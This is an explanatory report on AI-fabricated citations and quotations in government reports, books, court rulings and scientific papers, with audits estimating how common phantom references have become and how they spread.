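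Nobody in the administration confirmed that AI was involved, but the evidence for it is strong. A Washington Post analysis, which ran in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, found that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once and at least 21 links were dead. Some links also contained a tag that ChatGPT leaves in its citations. The tag indicates that somebody used ChatGPT to collect sources, but one tagged link led to a real article about baby formula, so the tag does not establish where each of the missing papers came from. When reporters asked whether AI was used in the report, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred them to the health department, which did not answer Tuquero's inquiry.

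Leavitt blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not negate the substance of the report. Georges Benjamin, executive director of the American Public Health Association, said the report could not be used for any policymaking. For the claim about adolescent anxiety, the White House found a real source with similar figures. But its correction on asthma changed the substance. It deleted the claim that 25–40% of mild cases were overprescribed and wrote only that there was evidence of overprescription.

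The White House began replacing citations within hours. It noted the changes at first, according to *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025), but the Post found that officials removed mentions of "corrected hyperlinks" from the file that same afternoon. NOTUS counted at least 18 altered citations and found new errors among them. Officials replaced the misused antidepressant review with a paper by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who said this citation was wrong too.

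### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet had approved it. On 25 April the news site News24 reported that the draft contained fictitious references. At least six of the 67 were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft on 26 April.

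In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Malatsi said that the problem had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, and that the most plausible explanation was unverified AI-generated citations. Two officials later acknowledged that they had used ChatGPT to edit the document and had not disclosed this during drafting. The department suspended both while it investigated.

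ChatGPT may not have been the only source of the fictitious references. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told Parliament in May that the references came from a Chilean document, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. If the fictitious references were already in that document, South Africa had copied someone else's fabrications. They could also have been introduced during translation or editing. When the committee's chairperson asked whether the fictitious references in the policy had come from the Chilean text, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way.

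Members of Parliament doubted that two officials alone were to blame for a failure that had passed through drafting, review and approval. Malatsi agreed that the department's systems were at fault as well as its people. In September he said, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which became the headline of Whitehead (2026).

The department appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the next draft and its references. It first aimed to publish that draft in January 2027, but Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that it later aimed to publish by March. Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that in late November the officials redrafting the policy told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief members on it. About six bad references have therefore delayed the policy by most of a year, though some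 of that delay may have other causes.

News24 also found fictitious and unverifiable references in a Department of Home Affairs white paper on citizenship and immigration. Cabinet had approved that document too, and the department moved to suspend two senior officials, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026).

### Quotations that nobody said

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on what people believe, came out in May 2026. Five days later, New York Times reporter Benjamin Mullin rang to ask about a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days after that, the Times reported on its front page that AI had made up quotations in the book. Organisers cancelled events, and one podcast dropped an interview it had already recorded.

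The fullest account comes from the book's author, Rosenbaum (2026), who says in *I wrote The Future of Truth* that 26 quotations did not hold up. He insists that he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, as he had disclosed in the acknowledgments. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Its editors and proofreaders questioned citations as well as wording and caught many of the obvious errors, such as dead links and false identifiers, but they missed the quotations that read well.

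Rosenbaum believes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, an author who uses AI to polish a paragraph could lose an accurate quotation in it. But this may not explain every case, since Rosenbaum says the journalist Kara Swisher never said the words the book attributed to her. He accepts responsibility for missing the errors. For the new edition, he corrected Swisher's quotation and confirmed it with her by text message.

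The New York Times itself made a similar mistake when it published an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, according to the July 2026 version of a running list of newsroom errors by Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*. Even a fair summary of a politician's views becomes a fabrication when someone puts quotation marks around it, and an editor who knows those views well may be especially likely to miss the error.

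Sometimes the invented person is the author. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, ran an AI-written column under the name of a writer who did not exist. Staff suspected nothing until the supposed writer sent an invoice in a different name. Tobitt notes that payment details had also exposed another fake freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard", at the magazine Wired the year before.

### Which checks failed

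| Publication | Who drafted it | Who exposed the errors | Time before exposure | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-Times reading list | Freelancer for a content supplier | Readers | 2 days | Admitted afterwards |
| Deloitte report | Consultancy staff | Academic, through a newspaper | About 7 weeks | Admitted after press questions |
| KPMG report | Consultancy | Detection company and a newspaper | About 8 months | Inferred |
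| MAHA report | Government commission | News site | 7 days | Inferred |
| South African AI policy | Department officials | News site | 15 days | Admitted after exposure |
| *The Future of Truth* | Named author | Newspaper reporter | 5 days | Disclosed in the book |

Outsourcing explains only part of this. The Sun-Times bought its list from a supplier that had bought it from a freelancer, and the Australian department relied on a consultancy. But South Africa's own officials drafted its policy, and Rosenbaum wrote his own book. A clearer common factor for the Sun-Times and the two governments is that those who approved the work at a late stage did not look up its sources. The Sun-Times trusted a fellow publisher, and South Africa's Cabinet approved a document even though the responsible department had not examined its bibliography.

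Careful editing of the prose did not catch every error either. Rosenbaum's editors made thousands of changes, and Deloitte's staff had reviewed the AI output. To catch the remaining errors, someone would have had to look up every title and compare every quotation with a recording or an original text, which would have been quick for a one-page reading list but tedious for a book with more than 400 citations.

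Malatsi blamed much of the South African failure on officials who had not said they were using AI. Disclosure would have given reviewers a reason to check more carefully, but Rosenbaum disclosed his use of AI and the errors still reached print. A general acknowledgment does not show an editor which quotations a model generated or altered.

Outsiders exposed the errors in all six cases in the table, but the table can't show how often internal checks work, because an editor who deletes a fake reference before publication usually leaves no public record. The Deloitte and Rosenbaum accounts both mention errors that reviewers caught. The errors that survive review are therefore likely to be more plausible than those a model typically produces, and judging a newsroom's checks only by its published failures would make them look worse than they are.

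### Errors without a complaint

Cases like these can show how a particular fabrication got into print and who failed to stop it, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many supplements, consultancy reports and policies passed through similar checks without any fabrications. A growing number of cases would not establish a trend either, because more people are now looking and will find more cases even if consultants become more careful. GPTZero found the KPMG report with an automated search for documents containing bad citations, and had already used its tools on a report by the Canadian arm of Ernst & Young, in which it judged most of the citations to be hallucinated.

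The times in the table are probably shorter than is typical, for the same reason. The table includes only errors that somebody noticed, mostly in prominent publications with many hostile or expert readers. An obscure report may have no readers who know the subject well enough to doubt its fake references.

Publishers do not always correct fabrications after they are discovered. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. EFF suspected AI but did not establish how the site had produced the articles. According to EFF's post on Techdirt, the site did not answer its attempts to make contact, and then published another article quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director called Jared Cohen. EFF could recognise these fabrications because it knows its own staff,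 but most readers of the site would have had no reason to doubt them.

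## Audits that count non-existent references in research papers

Researchers can count fabricated references across scientific papers instead of only documenting individual cases. Papers list their sources in a fairly standard form, and large databases record most of the works they might cite, so software can look up every reference in millions of papers. But lookups often fail for works that do exist.

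İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, redid an audit that had greatly overcounted fabricated references. The first version of the study had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. For the second version, İlter read the same bibliographies from the papers' source files instead of from PDFs, and searched by hand for the references that software could not resolve. None of the 939 references that the first version had classed as phantoms was fabricated. Some lookups had failed because a program added stray text to the end of valid identifiers. The second version found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14%. Nine of them were in papers from which the first version had extracted no citations.

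### Subtracting the ordinary errors

İlter could check doubtful references by hand because there were only 50 papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit that Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They come from three collections of preprints and one of journal articles: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and PubMed Central (biomedical journals, from which the researchers took a 10% random sample). The count had five steps:

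1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of academic work. It found 95.1% of the titles, which left 4.9% unmatched.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the unmatched references and removed those that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. This reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
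4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.
5. They estimated how far the share still unmatched had risen above its level before people widely used language models.

The last step is necessary because 1.54% of 111 million is about 1.7 million references, and most of those can't be AI fabrications. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2021, and 77 had none in 2025. The method attributes the extra 27, or 0.27%, to language models, but it can't identify which 27 of the 77 they are.

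These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references fabricated | Number in that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 for the whole of 2025 assumes that the trends continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total, although SSRN has by far the highest rate.

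Zhao and colleagues call their figure conservative because they allowed for differences in spelling and format and checked only whether the title existed. A reference with a real title and invented authors therefore counted as real. A fabricated reference also counted as real if several papers had already cited it and Google Scholar listed those citations.

The estimate could also be too high. It assumes that ordinary lookup failures would have stayed at their old level, but authors may now cite more recent preprints or other material that databases are slow to index. Two results suggest that this doesn't explain most of the rise. The estimated fabrication rate was higher in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44, and individual papers showed the same pattern.

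The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest that by then AI search tools and research assistants had begun to supply citations. But in the controlled tests, models with web search invented far fewer references than models without it. If the researchers are right, the number of authors who let a tool choose their references must have grown faster than the tools improved.

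### Which papers contain them

Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase in invented references came from papers with only a few of them, rather than from a small number of careless authors publishing papers full of them. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by 0.018 points. On arXiv, the increases were 3.6 and 0.1 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points, so it has gained a noticeable number of papers in which most of the references may be unreliable.

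The researchers could not tell whether any single reference was fabricated. To study who writes papers with fabricated references, they instead gave every unmatched reference a probability of being fabricated, based on how far that month's unmatched share exceeded the old level. In the example above, the probability in 2025 would be 27 in 77, or 35%. They then compared the papers with others from the same field and time.

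Last authors on papers with fabricated references had published much less by 2022 than last authors on the comparison papers: 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. By 2025 the gap had closed, because these authors had increased their output much faster. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references than large teams. An inexperienced author knows less of the literature, which makes an invented title harder to spot, and a small team has fewer people who might notice one.

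The fabricated references often credited real people. Their listed authors were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match anyone with a publication record, but those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, though the researchers describe this evidence as suggestive.

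The real references in the same papers leaned towards prominent authors too. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models also recommended many of the real references, which far outnumber the fabricated ones. But an inexperienced author working without a model might also cite mostly famous names, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's influence.

### What moderators and journals stop

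arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Even so, they reject many of the worst-affected manuscripts. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the estimated fabrication rate reached 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate among accepted ones. Most fabricated references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted, however, and the researchers estimate that 78.8% got through.

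Journals seldom remove fabricated references before publication. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The top tenth of biomedical journals by impact had lower rates of fabricated references and the bottom tenth had higher ones, but among the rest the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no steady trend.

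The 85.3% figure excludes papers that journals turned down, because those have no published version to compare. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a news feature in Nature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) quote Alison Johnston, an editor of the Review of International Political Economy, who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI, told them that his company's reference checker flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work. Shockman sells the checker to publishers, but his claim is compatible with the 85.3% figure, because journals may keep out many fabrications by rejecting whole papers while leaving most of those in the papers they accept.

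Some non-existent works also have entries in Google Scholar, which lists works that other papers cite even when it hasn't found the works themselves. An author who looks up such a work may therefore conclude that it is real. Zhao and colleagues found that references to such works had become more common in all four collections since 2024.

### The Lancet audit

Another large audit, with Maxim Topaz of Columbia University as lead author, appeared in May 2026 as a letter to The Lancet. Topaz also led the test of 26 models. His team examined 2.47 million papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, all from PubMed Central's open-access collection. According to HealthDay (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references, and the researchers kept only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier.

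The audit team compared each reference with the record its identifier led to. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), a reference counted as fabricated if it didn't match that record and its title was also missing from the main scholarly databases. The team used AI to set aside harmless discrepancies, such as abbreviated titles, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

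This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers grew from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, though 18 of the 30 references in one paper appeared to be fabricated. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because doctors and other researchers often read a review in place of the studies it covers.

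Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. The team had validated its approach on 500 records. Practical Neurology notes that this validation tested how many of the flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references the system had missed.

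### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The Lancet team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central, which is about 65 times as high. They estimated 8,140 fabricated references for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet team found in more than three years of papers.

Part of the gap arises because the audits cover different periods. The 0.004% is an average that includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare. According to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, the Lancet audit found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. The papers had an average of about 39 references with identifiers, so the later figure is about 0.013% of those references. Comparing similar dates reduces the gap from about 65-fold to about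 20-fold.

The restriction to references with identifiers could explain most of the rest. A non-existent work has no PubMed record, so a reference to it could enter the Lancet audit only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article argued that publishers or PubMed Central often add these identifiers by automatic matching. If so, the audit would mainly catch fabrications that the matching had linked to the wrong paper. The same commenter described a materials-science article with at least nine fabricated references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit could not have included this article because PubMed Central did not hold it.

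The excluded references could explain the gap. The papers in the Lancet audit had about 51 references each, of which about 12 had no PubMed identifier. At a rate of 0.27%, 10,000 such papers would contain about 1,370 fabricated references, compared with the 51 that the team found. If all the others were among the references without identifiers, about 1.1% of that group would be fabricated. This is only a calculation, since neither team published a rate for the group, but 1.1% is not implausible.

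The two teams also set different standards of proof. The Lancet audit counted a reference only if it failed several tests, and excluded doubtful cases. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole increase in unmatched references, which can include real works whose titles a model has garbled, fabrications by paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers), and works that the databases had not yet indexed.

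İlter's second count is a rough check on the other two estimates, because it did not depend on a baseline or on PubMed identifiers. Its rate of fabricated references was 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). That is below Zhao and colleagues' arXiv estimate of 0.39% but more than ten times the Lancet audit's rate for late 2025. The sample was small and covered only surveys about language models, and 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from two papers. Even so, the result suggests that the Lancet figure should be read as a minimum. The arXiv estimate is probably closer to the true total, but could be a few times too high.

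### Conference papers and a wider sample

Several smaller audits report the share of papers with at least one bad reference. This figure is much higher than the share of all references that are bad, because each paper has dozens of references.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with references that mentioned one of these venues or arXiv but whose titles had no close match in the databases. The researchers then checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping at the first fabricated one. They found fabrications in 295 papers, a tenth of those flagged. A single flagged reference was usually a false alarm, but about three-quarters of the papers with four or more flagged references had at least one fabrication.

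The number of affected papers rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences. Papers from both years went through the same hand check, so false alarms can't explain the increase. The true numbers are probably higher, since the software ignored references to books and most journals.

*GhostCite* (2026) also shows the need for checking by hand. It covers 56,381 papers from leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its software flagged 2,530 references, and a month of manual review confirmed 739 of them as invalid. These were in 1.07% of the papers. The reviewers could not find most of the invalid references in any major database, and the rest cited real works with wrong details.

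The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Its staff confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in conferences. Fortune (2026) reports that another one, ICLR, had hired it to check submissions.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built a free tool, RefChecker, and got a higher count still. Their paper, *Phantom References*, found that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contained at least two references that were probably fabricated. They counted works that do not exist and works with substantially wrong author lists, but not errors in the year or venue. GPTZero also counted real titles with invented authors, so the definition can't explain the whole difference between the two counts. Some of the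 difference may come from real references that RefChecker wrongly flagged. When Badalova and Mayr tried it on 104 references, it caught 32 of the 33 bad ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The NeurIPS audit used a stricter rule than that test, so its error rate should be lower, but one in twenty may still be too high. GPTZero's figure may be too low, since its staff reviewed only what the software had flagged.

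Naddaf and Quill looked beyond computer science. Nature's news team and Grounded AI took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, split equally among five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked them by risk, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 turned out to be real, and the remaining 13 cases were unclear.

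At least 65 of the 4,000 publications in the sample contained an invalid reference, and the software found some risk in a few hundred more that nobody checked by hand. The same rate across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 would mean more than 110,000 with an invalid reference, but the sample can't really support that estimate because its five large publishers are not typical of all publishing.

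| Audit | Papers | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit | Biomedical, 2025 | 0.2% |
| Lancet audit | Biomedical, early 2026 | 0.4% |
| *GhostCite* | AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | 1.1% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-technology conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5%, with two or more |

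Much of the variation comes from differences in fields and methods, so the table does not show who cites most carelessly. When researchers applied the same method to successive years, the share rose each time.

Few counts cover 2026 so far. *Testing Our Foundations*, which follows computing-education research into that year, confirmed 30 fabricated references from 464 candidates. They appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or later. At SIGCSE TS, a large conference in the field, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. During final checks for its 2026 conference, ACL found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works and rejected them before publication. This number is not comparable with the earlier ACL count, which covered published papers.

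None of these counts shows a decline yet. But papers published in early 2026 were written with older models. The models that rarely invented references in Queen and Zou's test came out as late as September, so their effect on published work would not show up in any of these audits.

### Whether a model wrote a particular reference

The timing of the rise and its link with AI-assisted writing make language models the most likely main cause, but neither proves that a model invented any particular reference. According to Practical Neurology, the Lancet team said it could not determine the cause and listed paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possibilities. The ACL chairs avoided the question by rejecting papers with non-existent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated".

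An author can also publish a fabricated reference without using AI. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", listed as an ACL 2024 paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. No such paper exists, but at least two papers cited it. An author could have imported the entry straight into a reference manager. According to Tay, 41.5% of the 97 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* said they copied bibliographic entries without checking them.

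To attribute a single reference to a language model, an investigator usually needs the author's account or a record of how they wrote the paper. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named Nature as the journal and gave an identifier that didn't lead to the preprint. Cabanac suspected AI and reported the paper. Brett Duane, a co-author, told Naddaf and Quill that the citation was corrupted and had come from a language model's suggestion. The dental journal corrected the reference in March 2026 to cite the real preprint.

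## Studies of how a published fabrication is repeated

Cabanac noticed the corrupted reference to his work. When nobody notices a reference to a non-existent work, other authors may cite that work too. A reference that several later works repeat is called a phantom reference. AI search tools can also find the pages that cite the non-existent work and present it as real. Researchers have documented both kinds of repetition, but it is hard to establish how often they happen, because the same fabrication can appear in many places without anyone having copied it.

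### The paper that Ben Williamson never wrote

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, read a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. It cited him as the author of "Education governance and datafication", an article in the European Educational Research Journal. He had never written the article, though he writes about those subjects and has published in that journal. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) reports that a Google search then found the same title in a different journal, with a different year and page numbers, and with a second author, Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he has written other papers.

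In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) reports that Google Scholar listed a version credited to Williamson and Piattoeva, with 43 citations. The listing was one of Google Scholar's entries for works it has not found. Tay adds that library software can make such a work look even more real. If a journal's website links its references to a library's systems, a reader who clicks on the phantom reference may see what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request a copy.

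The 43 citing papers did not necessarily copy the reference from one another. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026), a study of 137 papers connected with this phantom, found exact duplication in only about 30% of cases. The fabricated references generally recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords. An author who copies a reference normally keeps its volume and page numbers, so many of the variants probably came from models that invented similar references separately.

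Even an exact match doesn't prove copying. The same study examined ten AI-written essays on datafication and school governance. Most of their references were real or partly accurate, but 9.2% were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom reference. The model may have found that version on the web, or it may have generated it again from the same likely parts. Exact matches were very rare in the test by Topaz and colleagues, but a title made of three of Williamson's usual keywords is more likely than most to be generated again independently.

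It is also uncertain whether a language model created the phantom. Tay found that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and suspects that people made at least some of these errors. But Tay also warns that the papers came from very poor sources whose dates may be wrong. The two versions that Williamson describes are dated 2021 and 2022, so a paper actually published in 2019 could not have cited either. Any citing paper dated 2019 must therefore have cited another version or have the wrong date.

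### Invented authors and false dates

*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which also shows that false dates are easy to produce, examines invented people rather than invented references. Language models asked to make up experts kept giving the same names. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 named "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of 30 answers. It named both Elena Vasquez and "Marcus Chen" in 23% of its answers when asked for a pair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was even more repetitive, naming "Aris Thorne" in up to 93% of its answers. The Vasquez and Chen pair almost disappeared from later versions of Claude, but 23% of 30 is only seven answers, so small differences between versions mean little.

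Brzozowski and Chung then looked for the names in published work. They searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for papers from two journals that do not exist, and found 1,655 records. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. The uploaders had dated the papers from 2020 to 2023, but the registration system's timestamps, which users can't change, showed that 99% were registered in March and April 2026. A pre-ChatGPT date on a citing paper is therefore weak evidence that a person made the error, unless an independent record confirms the date.

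The names have also appeared outside academic publishing. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) mentions a company with a founder called Elena Vasquez that was selling supposedly human-written medical research. A false rumour on Facebook about a nurse's dismissal also cited an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez".

All of this could happen without one writer copying another. Two people who separately ask Claude for an expert can both get the name Elena Vasquez, just as two people can separately get the datafication article. Some of the papers seem to have had little influence. A ResearchGate profile under the name Mei-Lin Zhang listed 35 papers in unrelated fields, several with Vasquez as a co-author, and none had been cited as of May 2026. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the Zenodo records have real DOIs, so academic databases could collect them automatically.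 The papers could therefore be repeated more widely, but this doesn't show that other researchers have relied on them.

### A phantom from before language models

Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of international management, traced a much older phantom reference to author guidelines from the publisher Elsevier. The guidelines showed how to format a reference using an invented article, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, dated 2000. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, noticed the reference because the first author's name resembled that of a former colleague. He looked for the article but couldn't find it.

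In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found 398 citations to an invented article in papers indexed by Web of Science, a selective database of academic work. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, and almost two-thirds of those papers were in Procedia, an Elsevier series. Harzing found the likely explanation in a conference's submission template, which was laid out as a whole paper and included the invented article in its reference list. Authors were supposed to replace the contents with their own, but some apparently forgot to delete the example.

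Authors forgetting to delete the example doesn't explain every citation. Harzing obtained 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that cited the phantom, and eight of those 12 used it to support statements that had nothing to do with scientific writing. Harzing suspects that numbered references made the mistakes harder to see, and that typesetting software may have contributed. For example, if an author leaves the example at the top of the reference list and adds a real source below it, every "[1]" meant for the real source will point to the phantom.

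Researchers kept citing the phantom reference after the publicity. *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) reports that it had more than 500 citations by November 2019. Nineteen journal articles cited it in 2018 and 2019. Harzing could read 11 of them in full, and eight of those used it to support an unrelated claim.

This case shows that a non-existent work can collect hundreds of citations without AI, but most of the authors probably took it from a template, not from one another's papers. It also appeared in fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 papers that Procedia had published. Simkin and Roychowdhury, whom Tay cites, estimated in 2003 that only about 20% of citers read the original, which is better evidence that authors copy references without reading the works. That habit is older than language models, but they give careless authors many more non-existent works to copy.

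### Invented cases in court rulings

A fabrication in a court ruling could do more damage than one in a conference paper, because other courts may treat the ruling as authority. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court refused a wife's request to reopen her divorce, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order, according to the Georgia Court of Appeals. When the wife pointed out the non-existent cases on appeal, the lawyer responded with 11 more citations that were either fabricated or irrelevant. The appeals court, which suspected the use of generative AI, threw out the order on 30 June 2025 and fined the lawyer.

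In this case, fabrications passed from a lawyer's draft into a judge's ruling, and the judge's signature gave them an authority they had lacked. However, the opinion does not establish that a model wrote the draft, and the appeals court intervened before the order could settle the case.

Two US federal judges also withdrew faulty orders in July 2025. Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case in New Jersey misstated the outcomes of real cases and attributed invented quotations to them. Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law against diversity programmes named people who were not parties to the case. In letters Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

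The federal orders are better evidence of how fabrications get published than of how they are repeated, because the judges' own staff introduced the errors rather than copying them from a lawyer's filing. In all three cases, the losing side had a strong reason to check the ruling. Academic papers seldom have an opponent with such a reason to check them, so a phantom reference may last longer in a journal than an invented case does in a contested lawsuit.

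### How AI search tools confirm a phantom

AI search tools can treat a citation to a non-existent work as evidence that the work exists. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the datafication article. It answered that the article was real and gave as its source a page from another journal that had cited the fake article. The paid version sometimes identified the article as fake after finding a social media post about it, but its conclusions changed with the wording of the question.

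Search can also expose a fabrication. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026) describes an exchange in which ChatGPT presented a reference as genuine without searching the web, then identified it as non-existent when it could search. Whether search exposes a fabrication probably depends on which pages it finds, and for an obscure fabricated reference, most of those may be papers that cite it.

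Tay argues that tools restricted to academic databases are safer, and describes one way to build them. The software attaches a code to every document it retrieves, and the model cites documents only by these codes. A separate program then checks each code and replaces it with the stored reference. Because the model never writes the title or authors, it cannot invent them. It can still misrepresent what a document contains, and the database itself may include fabricated papers. Brzozowski and Chung found that Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, lists two papers by "Elara Voss", a name that GPT models often give to invented characters.

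### Bixonimania

Both chatbots and researchers have repeated claims about bixonimania, a disease that Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented as a hoax. The team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Its symptoms supposedly included sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, caused by blue light from screens.

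The condition's name was a clue because, as Mind Matters explains, "-mania" is a psychiatric term that no real eye condition would have in its name. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, supposedly worked at "Asteria Horizon University" in a Californian city that doesn't exist. The preprints credited funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a criminal in *The Simpsons*, for "its work in advanced trickery".

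By April 2024 three chatbots had treated the condition as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Later accounts in Smithsonian and Scientific American suggest that chatbots could still mention it in 2025.

Three researchers at a medical institute in India also cited the preprints as legitimate sources in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, the journal retracted their paper after the hoax came to light. The researchers almost certainly didn't read the preprints closely, and the paper's reviewers evidently didn't look them up. It is unknown whether an AI tool had suggested the preprints.

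### Retrieval, training or playing along

The chatbots answered within weeks of the first posts, which suggests, as do the models' knowledge cutoffs, that they retrieved the information from the web. According to OpenAI's documentation, the models in ChatGPT at that time had cutoffs no later than December 2023, so they could not have learned from training about a condition that first appeared in 2024. Copilot was built on Microsoft's Bing search engine and could look up new pages.

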